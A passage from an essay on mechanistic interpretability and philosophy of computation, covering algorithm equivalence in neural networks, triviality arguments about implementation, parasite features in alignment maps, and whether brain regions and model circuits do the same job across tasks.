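|---|---|
| The answers | Same |
| The strategy of combining clues from several circles | Same |
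| What happens to the two numbers on one circle | Different |
| The individual weights | Different, as they are for two separately trained Clock networks |

The facts about the two procedures are the same in every row. Later researchers use both descriptions, and *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports the two algorithms and their unification within a few lines of each other. The two descriptions support different predictions. McCracken and colleagues used the abstract algorithm to predict that the number of circles would grow only with the logarithm of the number of values, and they confirmed this for networks of both designs. Separating Clock from Pizza doesn't improve that prediction, but it is necessary for predicting which sums a network with only one circle will get wrong.

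But part of the dispute is about facts. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that trained networks do not use Clock as the 2023 study described it. They examined one Clock network and one Pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues. In both, the values entering the neurons for a given circle formed the same disc of midpoints, and two coordinates accounted for over 99% of the variation. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, however, they found small but statistically clear differences between the two designs.

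Zhong and colleagues measured how far a network's score for the correct answer is independent of the distance between the inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The value was 0.17 for their Pizza network and 0.85 for their Clock network. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports values between 0.976 and 0.990 for all its networks trained on addition with 31 numbers, so these networks clearly lack Pizza's dependence on distance. But that doesn't establish that they add angles, because Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found high values in networks that keep the two inputs side by side in the first layer. Further experiments, rather than a choice of purpose, will have to settle whether any trained network uses Clock.

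### Comparing models without interpreting them

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, offer a way to judge whether two models use the same algorithm without first finding out what it is. They call an algorithmic explanation of a model an interpretation. Two interpretations are equivalent if every model that fits one also fits the other. Nobody can check every such model, so their procedure, Congruity, relies on samples:

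1. Make a variant of each model by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. The variant should have the same interpretation as the original.
2. Check whether the first model's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the second model. Two sets of activations are similar if a linear formula can convert each into the other with little error.
3. Do the same for the second model, comparing its own variant with the first model.
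4. Repeat with new variants. The score is 0 if a model's own variant is always the more similar one. It is 1 if this happens only half the time, since the other model is then as good a match as a variant.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on models whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six programs that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, and produced 100 transformers for each program. Four programs begin by sorting the numbers, and the other two look for duplicates. Transformers based on the same program got high scores. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting programs and the others. The method therefore distinguished both the individual algorithms and the broader kinds they belong to.

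They then compared language models on texts like the one in which Robert gives a ring to Matthew. Earlier studies had found one circuit for this task in the GPT-2 family of models and a different one in the Pythia family. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, and 0.13 between them. This is weaker evidence, because models in one family share their training data and much of their design, which could make their activations similar whatever algorithm they use. In a third test, on GPT-2 alone, naming parts of speech was more similar to predicting closing brackets or the ends of sentences than to predicting words in general.

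Researchers who use the method must still choose a grain, because the alterations they allow in step 1 determine the level at which they compare the models. Sun and Toneva prove that if we leave the level open, any two models with the same outputs on a task count as equivalent. The simple part of the proof is that we can describe each model as a single step from input to output, and at that level the two descriptions are identical.

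### Does this make sameness arbitrary?

If the standard of sameness depends on purpose, it may seem that anyone can make two computations count as the same by picking a convenient purpose. Claims about what a network computes would then depend more on the researcher's choice of purpose than on the network.

But once we have chosen a purpose, we cannot choose which groupings serve it. Suppose we want to predict which sums a Pizza network with 12 numbers will get wrong if it has only one circle. Grouping sums by the distance between their inputs works, but grouping them by their answer doesn't, because the network gets 3 + 5 right and 1 + 7 wrong, though both make 8. A grouping succeeds if what we learn about some members holds for the others in the respect we care about, which is the test Kim applied to jade.

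*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a circuit that the language model Llama-3.1-8B uses both for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month is six months after August. If we group these tasks together, we can predict that the model will also get new examples of both right, as long as the same circuit still controls its answers. If we grouped questions by topic instead, the one about August would belong with "Which month is Halloween in?", which requires no addition, so success on one would tell us little about the other. An experimenter could compare the two groupings by disabling the circuit. If the first grouping is right, the model should fail at sums and at counting months but still answer the Halloween question correctly.

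This reply requires a fairly specific purpose, because "understanding the network" is too vague to favour one grouping over another. Researchers also need to state their purpose before they see the results. Otherwise, they can still pick a purpose that suits the grouping they already have.

The view is hardest to accept for mental states. Whether an octopus is in pain doesn't seem to depend on what anyone wants to predict. A defender can reply that the view is only about computations. But anyone who thinks pain is a kind of computation can't give that reply, and needs at least one standard of sameness that holds whatever our purposes are.

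## Which mappings from a network to an algorithm should count

The causal abstraction view lets us re-describe a network's activations before we match them to an algorithm's variables, so how much it rules out depends on which re-descriptions we allow. If we allow all of them, almost any network implements almost any algorithm that gives the same answers, and saying that two activations carry the same value of a variable means very little. Philosophers encountered this problem long before anyone looked for algorithms in language models.

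### Rocks, walls and automata

In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, Putnam argues that every ordinary object realizes every finite automaton that takes no input. Suppose an automaton alternates between states A and B, and we watch a rock for four minutes. Light, heat and gravity from its surroundings keep changing the rock slightly, so it is never in the same physical condition twice. We can define A as "any condition the rock was in during the first or third minute" and B as "any condition it was in during the second or fourth". The rock then goes through A, B, A, B, just as the automaton does, and we could get any other sequence by defining the states differently. For systems with inputs and outputs, Putnam drew the weaker conclusion that a system that gives the right outputs realizes every automaton with the same outputs. If so, a functionalist's claims about inner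 states add nothing to a description of behaviour.

John Searle made a similar claim in 1990 about the wall behind him. He said the wall contains so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements must have the same structure as WordStar, a word processor of the time, so the wall is running WordStar. Unlike Putnam, who constructed such a pattern for the rock, Searle didn't construct one. He used the example to argue that physics alone never makes something a computer, and that observers assign computations to things. In 1992 he accepted that a stricter definition, one that mentions causes and what would have happened otherwise, might exclude the wall, but he thought computation would still depend on an observer.

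In his 1996 reply, Chalmers points out that Putnam's definitions cover only the four minutes that actually happened and don't specify what the rock would have done if it had started in B. But he found that a requirement about what would have happened excludes too little by itself, because any object that contains a clock and a dial can meet it for any automaton without inputs. He therefore also required a separate physical part for each component of a state. If an automaton has ten components with two values each, the object needs ten separate parts that would affect one another in the right way from any of 1,024 starting points. A rock has almost no chance of meeting that condition.

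Translations weaken this defence. After a translation, each "part" can be a mixture of every neuron in a layer, so the parts may be separate only in the translated description.

### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter and colleagues proved a result much like Putnam's for neural networks. They call a translation of a network's activations an alignment map. If we put no limit on these maps, then any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network, as far as interchange interventions can tell, provided that five assumptions hold:

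1. We could number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as we can with texts and digital images.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
3. In every layer, and for every possible answer, some activations would make the network give that answer.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to give each variable of the algorithm a neuron of its own, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
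5. The network solves the task.

The second assumption is the strictest. The small hand-built network that compares pairs violates it, because the inputs (0, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 0) produce the same activations in the first hidden layer. But Sutter and colleagues also prove that transformers with random starting weights almost surely satisfy it, if we ignore rounding.

The proof constructs an alignment map by giving each input a number. In a layer that has to hold one variable, the map sends the activations from each input to that input's number, repeated in every coordinate, so input 17 becomes (17, 17) and input 42 becomes (42, 42). Either coordinate identifies the input, so the first alone determines the variable's value. If we take input 17 as the base and swap in the first coordinate from input 42, we get (42, 17). No input has this label, so we can choose which activations it stands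 for. We run the algorithm on input 17 with the variable's value from input 42, then choose activations from which the network gives the same answer. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist, and there are enough of them that we never have to use the same ones twice. Once we have done this for every possible swap, the network's answer always matches the algorithm's.

The network contributes very little to this success. The codebook contains all the algorithm's predictions, and the network only has to turn activations into answers. Putnam similarly defined A and B after looking at what the rock did. The fifth assumption also resembles his conclusion about systems with inputs and outputs, that such a system implements every automaton with the same input-output behaviour.

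### Untrained networks that pass the test

A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone would find it in practice. Sutter and colleagues therefore searched for alignment maps with the same kind of training that distributed alignment search (DAS) uses, but replaced its rotations with small reversible neural networks. They scored the results by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

They began with the pair-comparing task. With rotations, IIA fell sharply in the third layer, as Geiger, Wu and colleagues had found, but the more flexible maps kept it close to perfect in every layer for two of the three algorithms. The fall therefore depends on the choice of map, although it had looked like evidence that the network combines its two comparisons before the third layer. The flexible maps also reached an IIA of over 80% on untrained networks with random weights. For the algorithm that only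 stores the first item, IIA stayed near 50% even with the flexible maps, which the researchers attribute to the maps still being too small.

In another experiment, the researchers trained each network to use one of two algorithms for the same task. The task involved three pairs of items, and the correct answer was "yes" if the second pair matched and at least one of the others did too. One algorithm first computes whether pairs 1 and 2 both match and whether pairs 2 and 3 both match. The other first computes whether pair 2 matches and whether pair 1 or pair 3 does. With rotations, IIA in the second layer was about 100% for the algorithm a network had learned, and about 75% or 65% for the other one. With flexible maps this difference almost disappeared, so the test could no longer identify which algorithm a network had learned.

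They also tried four sizes of language model from the Pythia family, from 31 million to 410 million weights. The texts resembled the one in which Robert gives a ring to Matthew. For example, two friends, Juana and Kristi, find a mango, and the text stops after "Kristi gave it to". The algorithm has a single variable for whether the giver is named first or second, and it outputs the other name. Only the two larger models learn this task, but with flexible maps, the algorithm perfectly matched untrained models of all four sizes.

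The test texts in that experiment were new, but the names in them had also appeared in the texts used to train the map. When the researchers used different names for training and testing, they could no longer find a match for the untrained 410-million-weight model. The fully trained model still matched perfectly with a flexible map and fairly well with a linear one. This suggests the map for the untrained model had memorised facts about particular names, much like the codebook in the proof.

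### Many explanations of one small network

Even if we match variables to whole neurons, one network can fit many explanations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* demonstrates this with a network small enough to search almost exhaustively. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. An algorithm can compute XOR in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or checking for "only the first" and "only the second" and combining the results.

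The researchers first looked for circuits by deleting parts of the network and checking whether the rest still computed XOR. They found 85 that did so perfectly. They then tried to label the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND or OR, in a way that fitted the neurons' activations. The circuits allowed 45,543 labellings in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit. In a separate search, they took two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' variables with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. They found 159 such matches, including some for each algorithm.

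As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to about four gates. The researchers also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 circuits in its last few layers alone.

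Some of this variety is harmless. A network with spare neurons may really contain several complete circuits for XOR, and insisting on one would then be a mistake. A more worrying problem is that two different *algorithms* can both score 100%, because we then can't use IIA to determine which steps the network goes through. According to the paper, we could accept this if we only want explanations that help us predict and control behaviour. Physicists similarly use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian form of mechanics, which describe the same motions in different terms. But anyone who says that two activations in this network carry the same value will have to specify which algorithm they are assuming.

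### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a natural response to the theorem, allowing only linear maps such as rotations, is not enough. In its thought experiment, we add one neuron to a language model that correctly writes "is" after singular subjects and "are" after plural ones. The neuron is −1 if the subject is masculine and +1 if it is feminine. It has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect what the model writes.

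We can still find a "feature" in this model through which the subject's gender controls the verb. Suppose the model writes "are" if *n*, its activation along a direction for grammatical number, is above zero, and "is" if *n* is below zero. Let *g* be the new neuron's activation. We can replace *g* and *n* with their sum and difference, which amounts to rotating by 45° and rescaling. Then we swap only the sum.

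| Run | *g* | *n* | *g* + *n* | *g* − *n* | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: "The man next to the counter" | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | is |
| Source: "The woman next to the counter" | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | is |
| Base with *g* + *n* from the source | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | are |

The two subjects differ only in gender, and the swap changed the verb even though gender has no influence on the verb in the model. The sum includes the difference in *g*, and converting back to *g* and *n* puts half of that difference into *n*. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a parasite feature. It combines a direction that separates the inputs with another that steers the output, although the two are not connected in the model.

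We can see from the general formula why linear maps make parasites easier to find than rotations do. If we swap one coordinate of a linear map, the new activation is

base + [**r** · (source − base)] **w**

The vector **r** determines which difference between the two inputs we read, and **w** the direction in which we move the base. In a rotation, **r** and **w** must be the same, so we have to compromise between reading gender and writing number. In the example, no rotation of *g* and *n* can raise *n* by more than 1, so the trick would fail if singular subjects had *n* = −2. Other invertible linear maps only need **r** · **w** = 1, so we can let **r** read gender alone and make the number component of **w** as large as we like.

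Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that one can find a parasite with an invertible linear map whenever one direction separates the inputs into two groups, a different direction steers the output, and the inputs within each group are similar enough. They prove the same for rotations under stricter conditions, including a wide gap between the two groups.

They then looked for parasites in real models, without adding any neurons. Their maps consisted of a rotation followed by a linear map on just two of the rotated coordinates. In the first task, a swap from a masculine to a feminine subject was supposed to make a plural verb more likely. The swap did this even on sentences they had not used to find the map. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best swaps changed the relative probability of singular and plural verbs about 17-fold, compared with about 8-fold for a rotation alone. In GPT-2 Medium, a rotation alone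 did as well as the larger class of maps, changing the relative probability about 13-fold. For comparison, swapping a genuine feature for grammatical number in Pythia-1B, from singular to plural subjects, changed it about 74-fold.

No researcher would believe that English speakers, or models trained on English, choose verbs by gender. The second task is more troubling because the feature is plausible. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, and it might do so by carrying a one, as children learn to do. Computing 27 + 64 = 91 requires carrying a one, unlike 18 + 11 = 29. If the model has a variable for the carry, then inserting its value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier work with rotations had failed to find such a variable, but a search over the slightly larger class of maps found one that worked well in layer 20.

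Two checks suggest that it is a parasite. When the researchers deleted the two dimensions that the map had found, the model's accuracy at addition fell only to 98.8%, compared with about 99.1% when they deleted two random dimensions. They also tested carries that change the answer by the wrong amount, such as 3 instead of 10, so that 91 would become 88. For every amount from 1 to 9, the swaps had the requested effect at least 96.6% of the time. No method of addition uses a carry like that, so success with 10 is poor evidence that the model uses the ordinary kind. The model may still have a real carry variable in some form that these maps can't find.

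In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described a related problem, an "interpretability illusion" that can arise when an experimenter swaps only part of an activation. The swap can combine a direction that later layers ignore with a "dormant" one, which can affect the output but doesn't vary across ordinary inputs. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that using directions that later layers ignore doesn't by itself make an explanation wrong, and that such explanations can still predict and control what a model does. Parasites are harder to defend in this way, because the two directions can both be active in ordinary runs and still be unrelated. In the agreement example, we know from grammar that gender and number are separate, but in cases like the carry we need further experiments to find out.

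### Simple maps and linear maps

One reply is to prefer simple alignment maps. In the 410-million-weight Pythia model, the most complicated map gave an IIA of nearly 100% throughout training, even before the model had learned anything. Simpler maps reached that level only later, and linear ones followed the model's own performance most closely. These results may suggest that a match means more when the map is simpler, but nobody knows how much accuracy to give up for simplicity. If a rotation gives an IIA of 90% and a small non-linear map gives 100%, no accepted rule determines which to believe. Researchers never settled the same problem for probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information from activations.

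In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a useful check on probes: train the probe on an arbitrary task as well, such as learning random labels for words. If the probe succeeds at that too, its success on the real task means little. The carry that changes a sum by 3 is a check of this kind. Such a check can show that a class of maps is too powerful, but it doesn't separate the good maps in that class from the bad ones.

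A better reason than simplicity for requiring linear maps is that each layer of a network begins by multiplying activations by weights, so it can pick up linearly encoded information in a single step. But in 2024, Róbert Csordás and colleagues found small recurrent networks that encode sequences nonlinearly, storing the items at different magnitudes instead of in different directions. A researcher who allowed only linear maps would wrongly conclude that these networks don't store the items separately. Sutter and colleagues add that a method can't reveal how networks encode information if it already assumes an answer. Some linear maps are also misleading, as parasites show.

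### Maps that work on new data

The codebook in the proof has no entries for inputs its author didn't consider. We could therefore require an alignment map to keep working on new inputs. The map for the untrained Pythia model would not meet this requirement, because it failed when the names changed. Geiger, Harding and Icard favour this kind of approach, and argue that questions about computation and representation are best studied in connection with generalization and prediction.

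In 2007, the philosopher Nicholas Shea gave a reason to count mappings based on clusters of activations rather than arbitrary groupings. Some networks learn to sort examples into categories and then sort new examples correctly. Shea explains this by the clusters that form in a hidden layer. Activations from examples of one category lie close together, a new example of that category falls into the same cluster, and the later layers treat everything in the cluster alike. He concludes that the clusters represent the categories. An arbitrary grouping of the same activations would fit the old examples equally well, but it would give no reason to expect success on the new ones.

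This requirement excludes memorised codebooks, but it has two problems. First, someone has to decide how different the new data must be. The map for the untrained Pythia model passed a test on new sentences and failed one on new names, and a map that passes with new names might fail with longer stories. If we demand success on every possible input, we also reject explanations that are correct for only some inputs. Second, parasites generalise. The researchers tested the carry on 1,000 sums not used to find the map. In another task, they made the topic of a sentence control whether Llama judged the sentence positive or negative. They found the map with words such as "movie" and "dinner" and tested it with others, such as "concert" and "breakfast". The swaps still made the intended judgement about 37 times more likely relative to the other. The direction that separates food from entertainment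 also applies to new words, so a parasite that relies on it will keep working.

### Vehicles that belong to the system

We could instead require each variable of the algorithm to correspond to something that the system itself uses. Philosophers call the states or parts of a system that carry information its vehicles. Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss two causal models, M and M*, that give the same answers. M is the familiar algorithm that compares two pairs, in which C is 1 if B₁ = B₂. In M*, D₁ records whether the first pair match, as B₁ does, but D₂ computes the whole answer from all four items in one step and C copies D₂, so nothing depends on D₁.

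We can still translate M* into M. Let B₁ be D₁, and let B₂ be 1 if D₁ = D₂ and 0 otherwise. We lose no information, because we can work out D₁ and D₂ from B₁ and B₂. The table shows what happens on the input (0, 0, 1, 0), where the first pair match and the second don't.

| | D₁ | D₂ | C | B₁ | B₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| We change D₁ to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
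| We change B₁ to 0 and keep B₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Changing D₁ doesn't affect the answer. When we change B₁, the answer changes as M predicts, but only because we also had to overwrite D₂ with the new answer. The translation, like the codebook, performs the computation that M* was supposed to perform. Someone who requires vehicles to belong to the system can deny that M* implements M, since no part of M* plays the role of B₂.

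It is hard to say which vehicles belong to a neural network. If only individual neurons do, we have to reject the rotated network that computes "and", although it clearly stores its two inputs separately. If any direction does, we have to accept parasites again, because the directions for gender and for number both really exist.

Geiger, Harding and Icard rely on three criteria for representation (information, use and the possibility of error) that Jacqueline Harding proposed in 2023. These criteria offer a way to decide which mappings count. D₁ and the added gender neuron both carry information, but nothing uses it, so they fail the criterion of use. The supposed carry in Llama probably fails this criterion too, because the model adds almost as well without the carry. IIA is a poor substitute for the criterion of use, since a swap can change the output through a direction unrelated to the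 information.

Applying the criterion of use takes extra experiments, and their results can mislead. Language models sometimes compensate when a researcher disables one of their parts, so a model may do well without a part that it normally uses. Sutter, Yao and colleagues acknowledge this about their own deletion test. They also recorded what the model writes at each point in the two dimensions they had found. For the real feature for grammatical number, singular and plural subjects each lay in the region where the model writes the matching verb form. For the parasites, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the output. This second test doesn't involve deletion, but it is easy only when the mapping singles out a few dimensions.

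Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins suggest setting the limit by observation. Two monkeys of the same species recognise objects in much the same way, but no neuron in one brain corresponds exactly to a neuron in the other. We can measure how flexible a map has to be to predict one monkey's neural activity from the other's, and Cao and Yamins argue that a map from a model to a brain should be about that flexible. The same idea could apply to artificial networks. We would train several networks from different random starting weights, find the simplest class of maps that converts one network's activations into another's, and allow only those maps when we look for algorithms.

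This would give a reason for choosing one class of maps over another, which the appeals to simplicity and linearity don't. But it assumes that the systems we use to set the limit work alike. Networks of nearly the same design may do modular addition in two different ways, and if we used both kinds to set the limit, we would allow maps flexible enough to hide the difference between them. The limit also applies to a whole class of maps. If converting one network into another takes general linear maps, the class will include maps that find parasites, so we would still have to check that the network uses what a particular map finds.

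## Whether one part does the same job in different tasks

An algorithm matched to a network on one task may also help us understand how it does a second task, if the network uses the same parts in the same way for both. Neuroscientists have argued for longer about whether a brain region does the same job in different tasks, because most regions are active in many tasks.

### Broca's area and the dispute in neuroscience

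Broca's area is a part of the left frontal lobe named after Paul Broca, the surgeon who claimed in 1861 that this lobe controls speech. Brain scans show activity there when people read sentences, but also when they hold things in memory or prepare a movement. We could conclude that the area has several functions, or that it has a single one, such as putting items into an ordered structure, which both sentences and movements need.

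In 2007 the philosopher Vincent Bergeron defended a view of the second sort, on which a region performs one type of computation whatever information it processes. *Carving the Mind at Its Homologous Joints* (2018) explains that such a computation might be hard to find because, even if a region contributes the same thing to every task, current theories of the mind may have no term for it. Anderson (2007) called for a vocabulary that describes what each area contributes without mentioning any particular kind of task.

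Michael Anderson's theory of neural reuse holds that the brain keeps putting existing structures to new uses. People on both sides of the dispute cite the evidence for reuse, because a structure can acquire a new use with or without changing what it does.

In 2005 the neuroscientists Cathy Price and Karl Friston proposed looking for one function per brain region to solve a practical problem. Klein illustrates the problem in *Cognitive Ontology and Region- versus Network-oriented Analyses* with a region on the underside of the left hemisphere. Researchers called it the visual word form area because it is more active when people see words than when they see checkerboards. But it is also active when people name pictures or colours, or read braille by touch, so we can't infer from activity there that someone is recognising a written word. Price and Friston suggested a more abstract label, "sensorimotor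 integration", which fits every task that activates the region, so we can safely infer that function from the activity.

Klein objects that the inference is now safe because its conclusion is so uninformative. Nearly all of the cortex integrates perception and movement in some sense, and it is hard to think of a theory of reading that the label would rule out. Klein compares the region to the pistons of a diesel truck. Normally they deliver power to the wheels, but when the driver uses the engine brake, they take power from the wheels and slow the truck down. A description that covers both roles is that pistons help the truck speed up, slow down or keep its speed, but this is true of everything under the hood.

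Some abstract descriptions of a part are true across tasks and still informative. Many computers have a routine for the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal down into frequencies. An image program uses it to find fine detail that can be discarded, and an audio program uses it to separate channels. The same description is true in both programs, and we can use it to predict much of what the routine will do in a third. We can always find a description that fits a part in every task by making it vague enough, so we need to check whether it still rules anything out.

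Klein prefers to tie each function to a context. If a region has a certain function in reading, and it is active during a task that counts as reading, we can infer that it has that function there. But it is hard to decide which tasks belong to the same context. Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues found a region that is more active when people look at faces than at houses, and took this as evidence of a specialised module for faces. Alumit Ishai and colleagues made the same comparison, but treated recognising faces and recognising houses as two cases of one process that differ only in how much they demand of it. The two groups disagreed about whether their participants were doing one task or two, and the scans alone weren't enough to decide.

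### Smaller parts, or several functions

A region may also seem to do several jobs because it contains several smaller regions. In *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca's Area*, a brain imaging study from 2012, participants read sentences and lists of made-up words, which were harder to remember. Within each person's Broca's area, the researchers looked for spots that responded more to the sentences and spots that responded more to the made-up words. They then measured how both sets of spots responded during arithmetic, memory and other tasks. They found language-selective regions next to regions that were active in many kinds of demanding tasks.

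According to *The Extended Language Network*, which covers 772 participants, the location of language areas varies from person to person. If researchers use the same coordinates for everyone, they will also include some neighbouring tissue that does something else. Broca's area therefore appears versatile partly because researchers describe the brain too coarsely.

This explanation doesn't work everywhere. In iCog's *Functional localisation*, the philosopher Daniel Burnston gives the example of area MT, a region of the visual cortex that textbooks describe as representing motion. More than 93% of its cells also represent rough depth, and many do so when nothing is moving. Mostly the same cells represent both motion and depth, so we can't divide MT into two smaller areas with one function each.

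Burnston concludes that a brain region's function depends on context, and that we should describe it with an open list of functions and the contexts in which the region performs them. Critics worry that such a list can't predict what the region will do in a new context. Burnston replies that researchers can start by hypothesizing that the region will do one of the things on the list. They may then confirm this, find that the region plays no part, or add a new function to the list.

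Barack (2024), in *Context and Neural Function*, takes a position between the two camps by separating what a part is competent to do from what it performs on a given occasion. MT can still signal motion when a monkey is looking at a still picture. Its competences can stay the same across contexts while its performance changes. Burnston had already answered a similar proposal by saying that we want to explain what a region contributes, and only its performance contributes anything. In a neural network we can investigate both competence and performance, because we can give a part inputs that it would not otherwise receive.

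### Repairing one task with the circuit for another

Merullo and colleagues did this with GPT-2 Medium and the two tasks introduced at the start, the ring text ("Robert gave a ring to") and the question about the colour of a pencil. They found the circuit for each task by path patching, a kind of activation swap that isolates one route through the model. To measure how head X directly affects a later part Y, they replaced X's activation with one from a different text and held every other later part at its original value until the change reached Y. They started with the heads that most affect the final word scores and worked backwards, next finding the heads that most affect those, and so on.

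The researchers kept the most important 2% of heads at each stage. Of the 32 heads this gave across the two tasks, 25 (78%) were in both circuits. The three inhibition heads and a "negative mover" head, which lowers the score of whatever word it attends to, were only in the circuit for the ring text. Three "content gatherer" heads, which pass on which object the question is about, were only in the circuit for the pencil text. When the researchers stopped the content gatherers from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about what the model would get by guessing among the three colours.

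Even without interference, GPT-2 Medium answers only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly. Its wrong answers are always the colour of another object on the table. The inhibition heads prevent this kind of mistake on the ring text, but on the pencil text they spread their attention over all the colours. Merullo and colleagues therefore forced the inhibition heads and the negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes.

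Part of this improvement is little evidence of shared circuits, because the negative mover head acts directly on the word scores, and forcing its attention alone raised accuracy to 78.1%. Forcing only the inhibition heads' attention raised accuracy to 81.5%, which is better evidence because these heads work mainly through the mover heads. The mover heads then attended less to the wrong colours, and their contribution to the correct answer roughly tripled. So the mover heads respond to inhibition on the pencil text much as they do on the ring text, although the model doesn't normally use this response.

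In Barack's terms, the inhibition heads are competent to do their job on the pencil text but don't perform it. The researchers had to supply the information about which colours were wrong, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could have produced the right signal itself. But it does support a constant description of the mover heads, "copies the word it attends to, and attends less to words that the inhibition heads mark". This description is specific enough to meet Klein's requirement, since it predicted the effect of an intervention in a second task.

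### Circuits that overlap with everything

The 78% overlap is weaker evidence than the repair, because two circuits might overlap whatever their tasks are. Merullo and colleagues point out that an earlier study of GPT-2 Small found a circuit for comparing years that shared almost nothing with the one for the ring text. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests for overlap more widely, across five language models and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, sentences like the ring text and school science questions.

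The study asks whether the circuit for a task is consistent, meaning that the same parts recur from one example to the next, and whether it is specific to that task. The procedure was as follows:

1. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, score every part of the model by its estimated effect on the answer, and call the top 10% the circuit for that example.
2. Call the parts that appear in at least half of these circuits the circuit for the task.
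3. To measure consistency, compute how much of an average example's circuit belongs to the task's circuit.
4. To measure specificity, set the task's circuit to zero and record how many percentage points of accuracy the model loses on the task. Then do the same with the circuits for the other five tasks, and subtract the average of those losses from the first.

If the model loses 60 points on addition when the addition circuit is removed, and an average of 59 when one of the other circuits is removed, the specificity gap is 1 point. The researchers ran the whole procedure twice, once with attention heads and MLP blocks as the parts and once with the individual neurons inside the MLP blocks. They also used two methods to estimate effects. The table gives the first method's results, with the second's in brackets.

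| | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parts in a model | 234 to 1,188 | 229,376 to 350,208 |
| Consistency (median) | 88.6% (78.4%) | 3.9% (4.5%) |
| Specificity gap | 0.7 points (5.4) | 29.4 points (26.8) |

Circuits made of heads and MLP blocks are therefore very stable across examples of a task. For most tasks, removing the circuit also does more damage than removing a random set of the same size and composition. But with the first method, removing another task's circuit does almost as much damage as removing the task's own. The circuits for addition and for science questions contain many of the same parts, but this doesn't show that the two tasks share an algorithm, since different algorithms can use the same parts.

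In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 parts were in the circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which attended mainly to the marker at the start of the text. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, found something similar in five other models, where every MLP block was in the circuit for every task. They call these blocks a backbone that runs through the whole model. This backbone can't explain the 78% overlap that Merullo and colleagues found, because they counted only attention heads.

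Removing the parts found in only one task's circuit usually harmed that task no more than the others. Addition was an exception. Without the parts found only in the addition circuit, the models lost 95% of their accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks.

### What changes at the level of neurons

Circuits made of neurons have the opposite problem, because they are specific but hardly any neuron recurs. In a model with 300,000 neurons, the circuit for one example would contain 30,000, and only about 1,200 of those (3.9%) would also be in the circuit for the task.

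One explanation is that the finer parts respond to the details of each example. Some neurons may matter for 27 + 64 and others for 18 + 11, while a head contributes to both sums. That would also explain why neurons distinguish tasks so well, since two tasks can share an MLP block without sharing its neurons. In Gemma-2-2B, the researchers also tried another kind of small unit called "features", which are patterns that a second network learns to pick out from the activations. Circuits made of features were about as specific as those made of neurons and only slightly more consistent.

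The low consistency doesn't establish multiple realization within a task, where different neurons do the same job on different inputs. The scores measure which neurons matter, and two neurons that matter on different examples may have different jobs. The scores are also noisy or at least hard to interpret. For heads and MLP blocks, the circuits that the two methods found for the *same* task had an average overlap of 0.23, on a scale where 1 means identical. The circuits that the first method found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Researchers who report that two tasks share a circuit should therefore say how they found it and what grain they used. The grain matters here for the same reason as in the dispute about hunger and brains.

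Hanna and colleagues used a stricter test than overlap to compare circuits. They ran the circuit for one task on another task, replacing activations in the rest of the model with those from a misleading input. If the circuit contains the parts needed for the second task, the model should still do well. They compared five tasks about the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject, with tasks that involve facts or reasoning.

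The linguistic circuits had barely more overlap in connections with one another (a median of 0.15) than with the other circuits (0.11). But when the researchers grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, the linguistic tasks formed their own cluster. The effect was small. A circuit for one linguistic task typically recovered 11% of the model's performance on another, while circuits from one group recovered 1% to 5% on tasks in the other group. The pattern was clearer when the researchers repeated the analysis with whole components and with neurons.

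The circuits for sentences like the ring text, for questions about coloured objects and for tracking objects in boxes had an above-average overlap of 0.27, but this grouping was much less clear when the researchers ran each circuit on the other tasks.

### The same heads, responding to different facts

Overlap can also hide differences. Mohapatra and Bassett kept the parts and the facts fixed and changed only the task. Their texts list three facts about arrows between points A, B and C, such as that the arrow from A to B is present and the one from B to C is absent. One instruction asks about fact 1 and another about fact 2.

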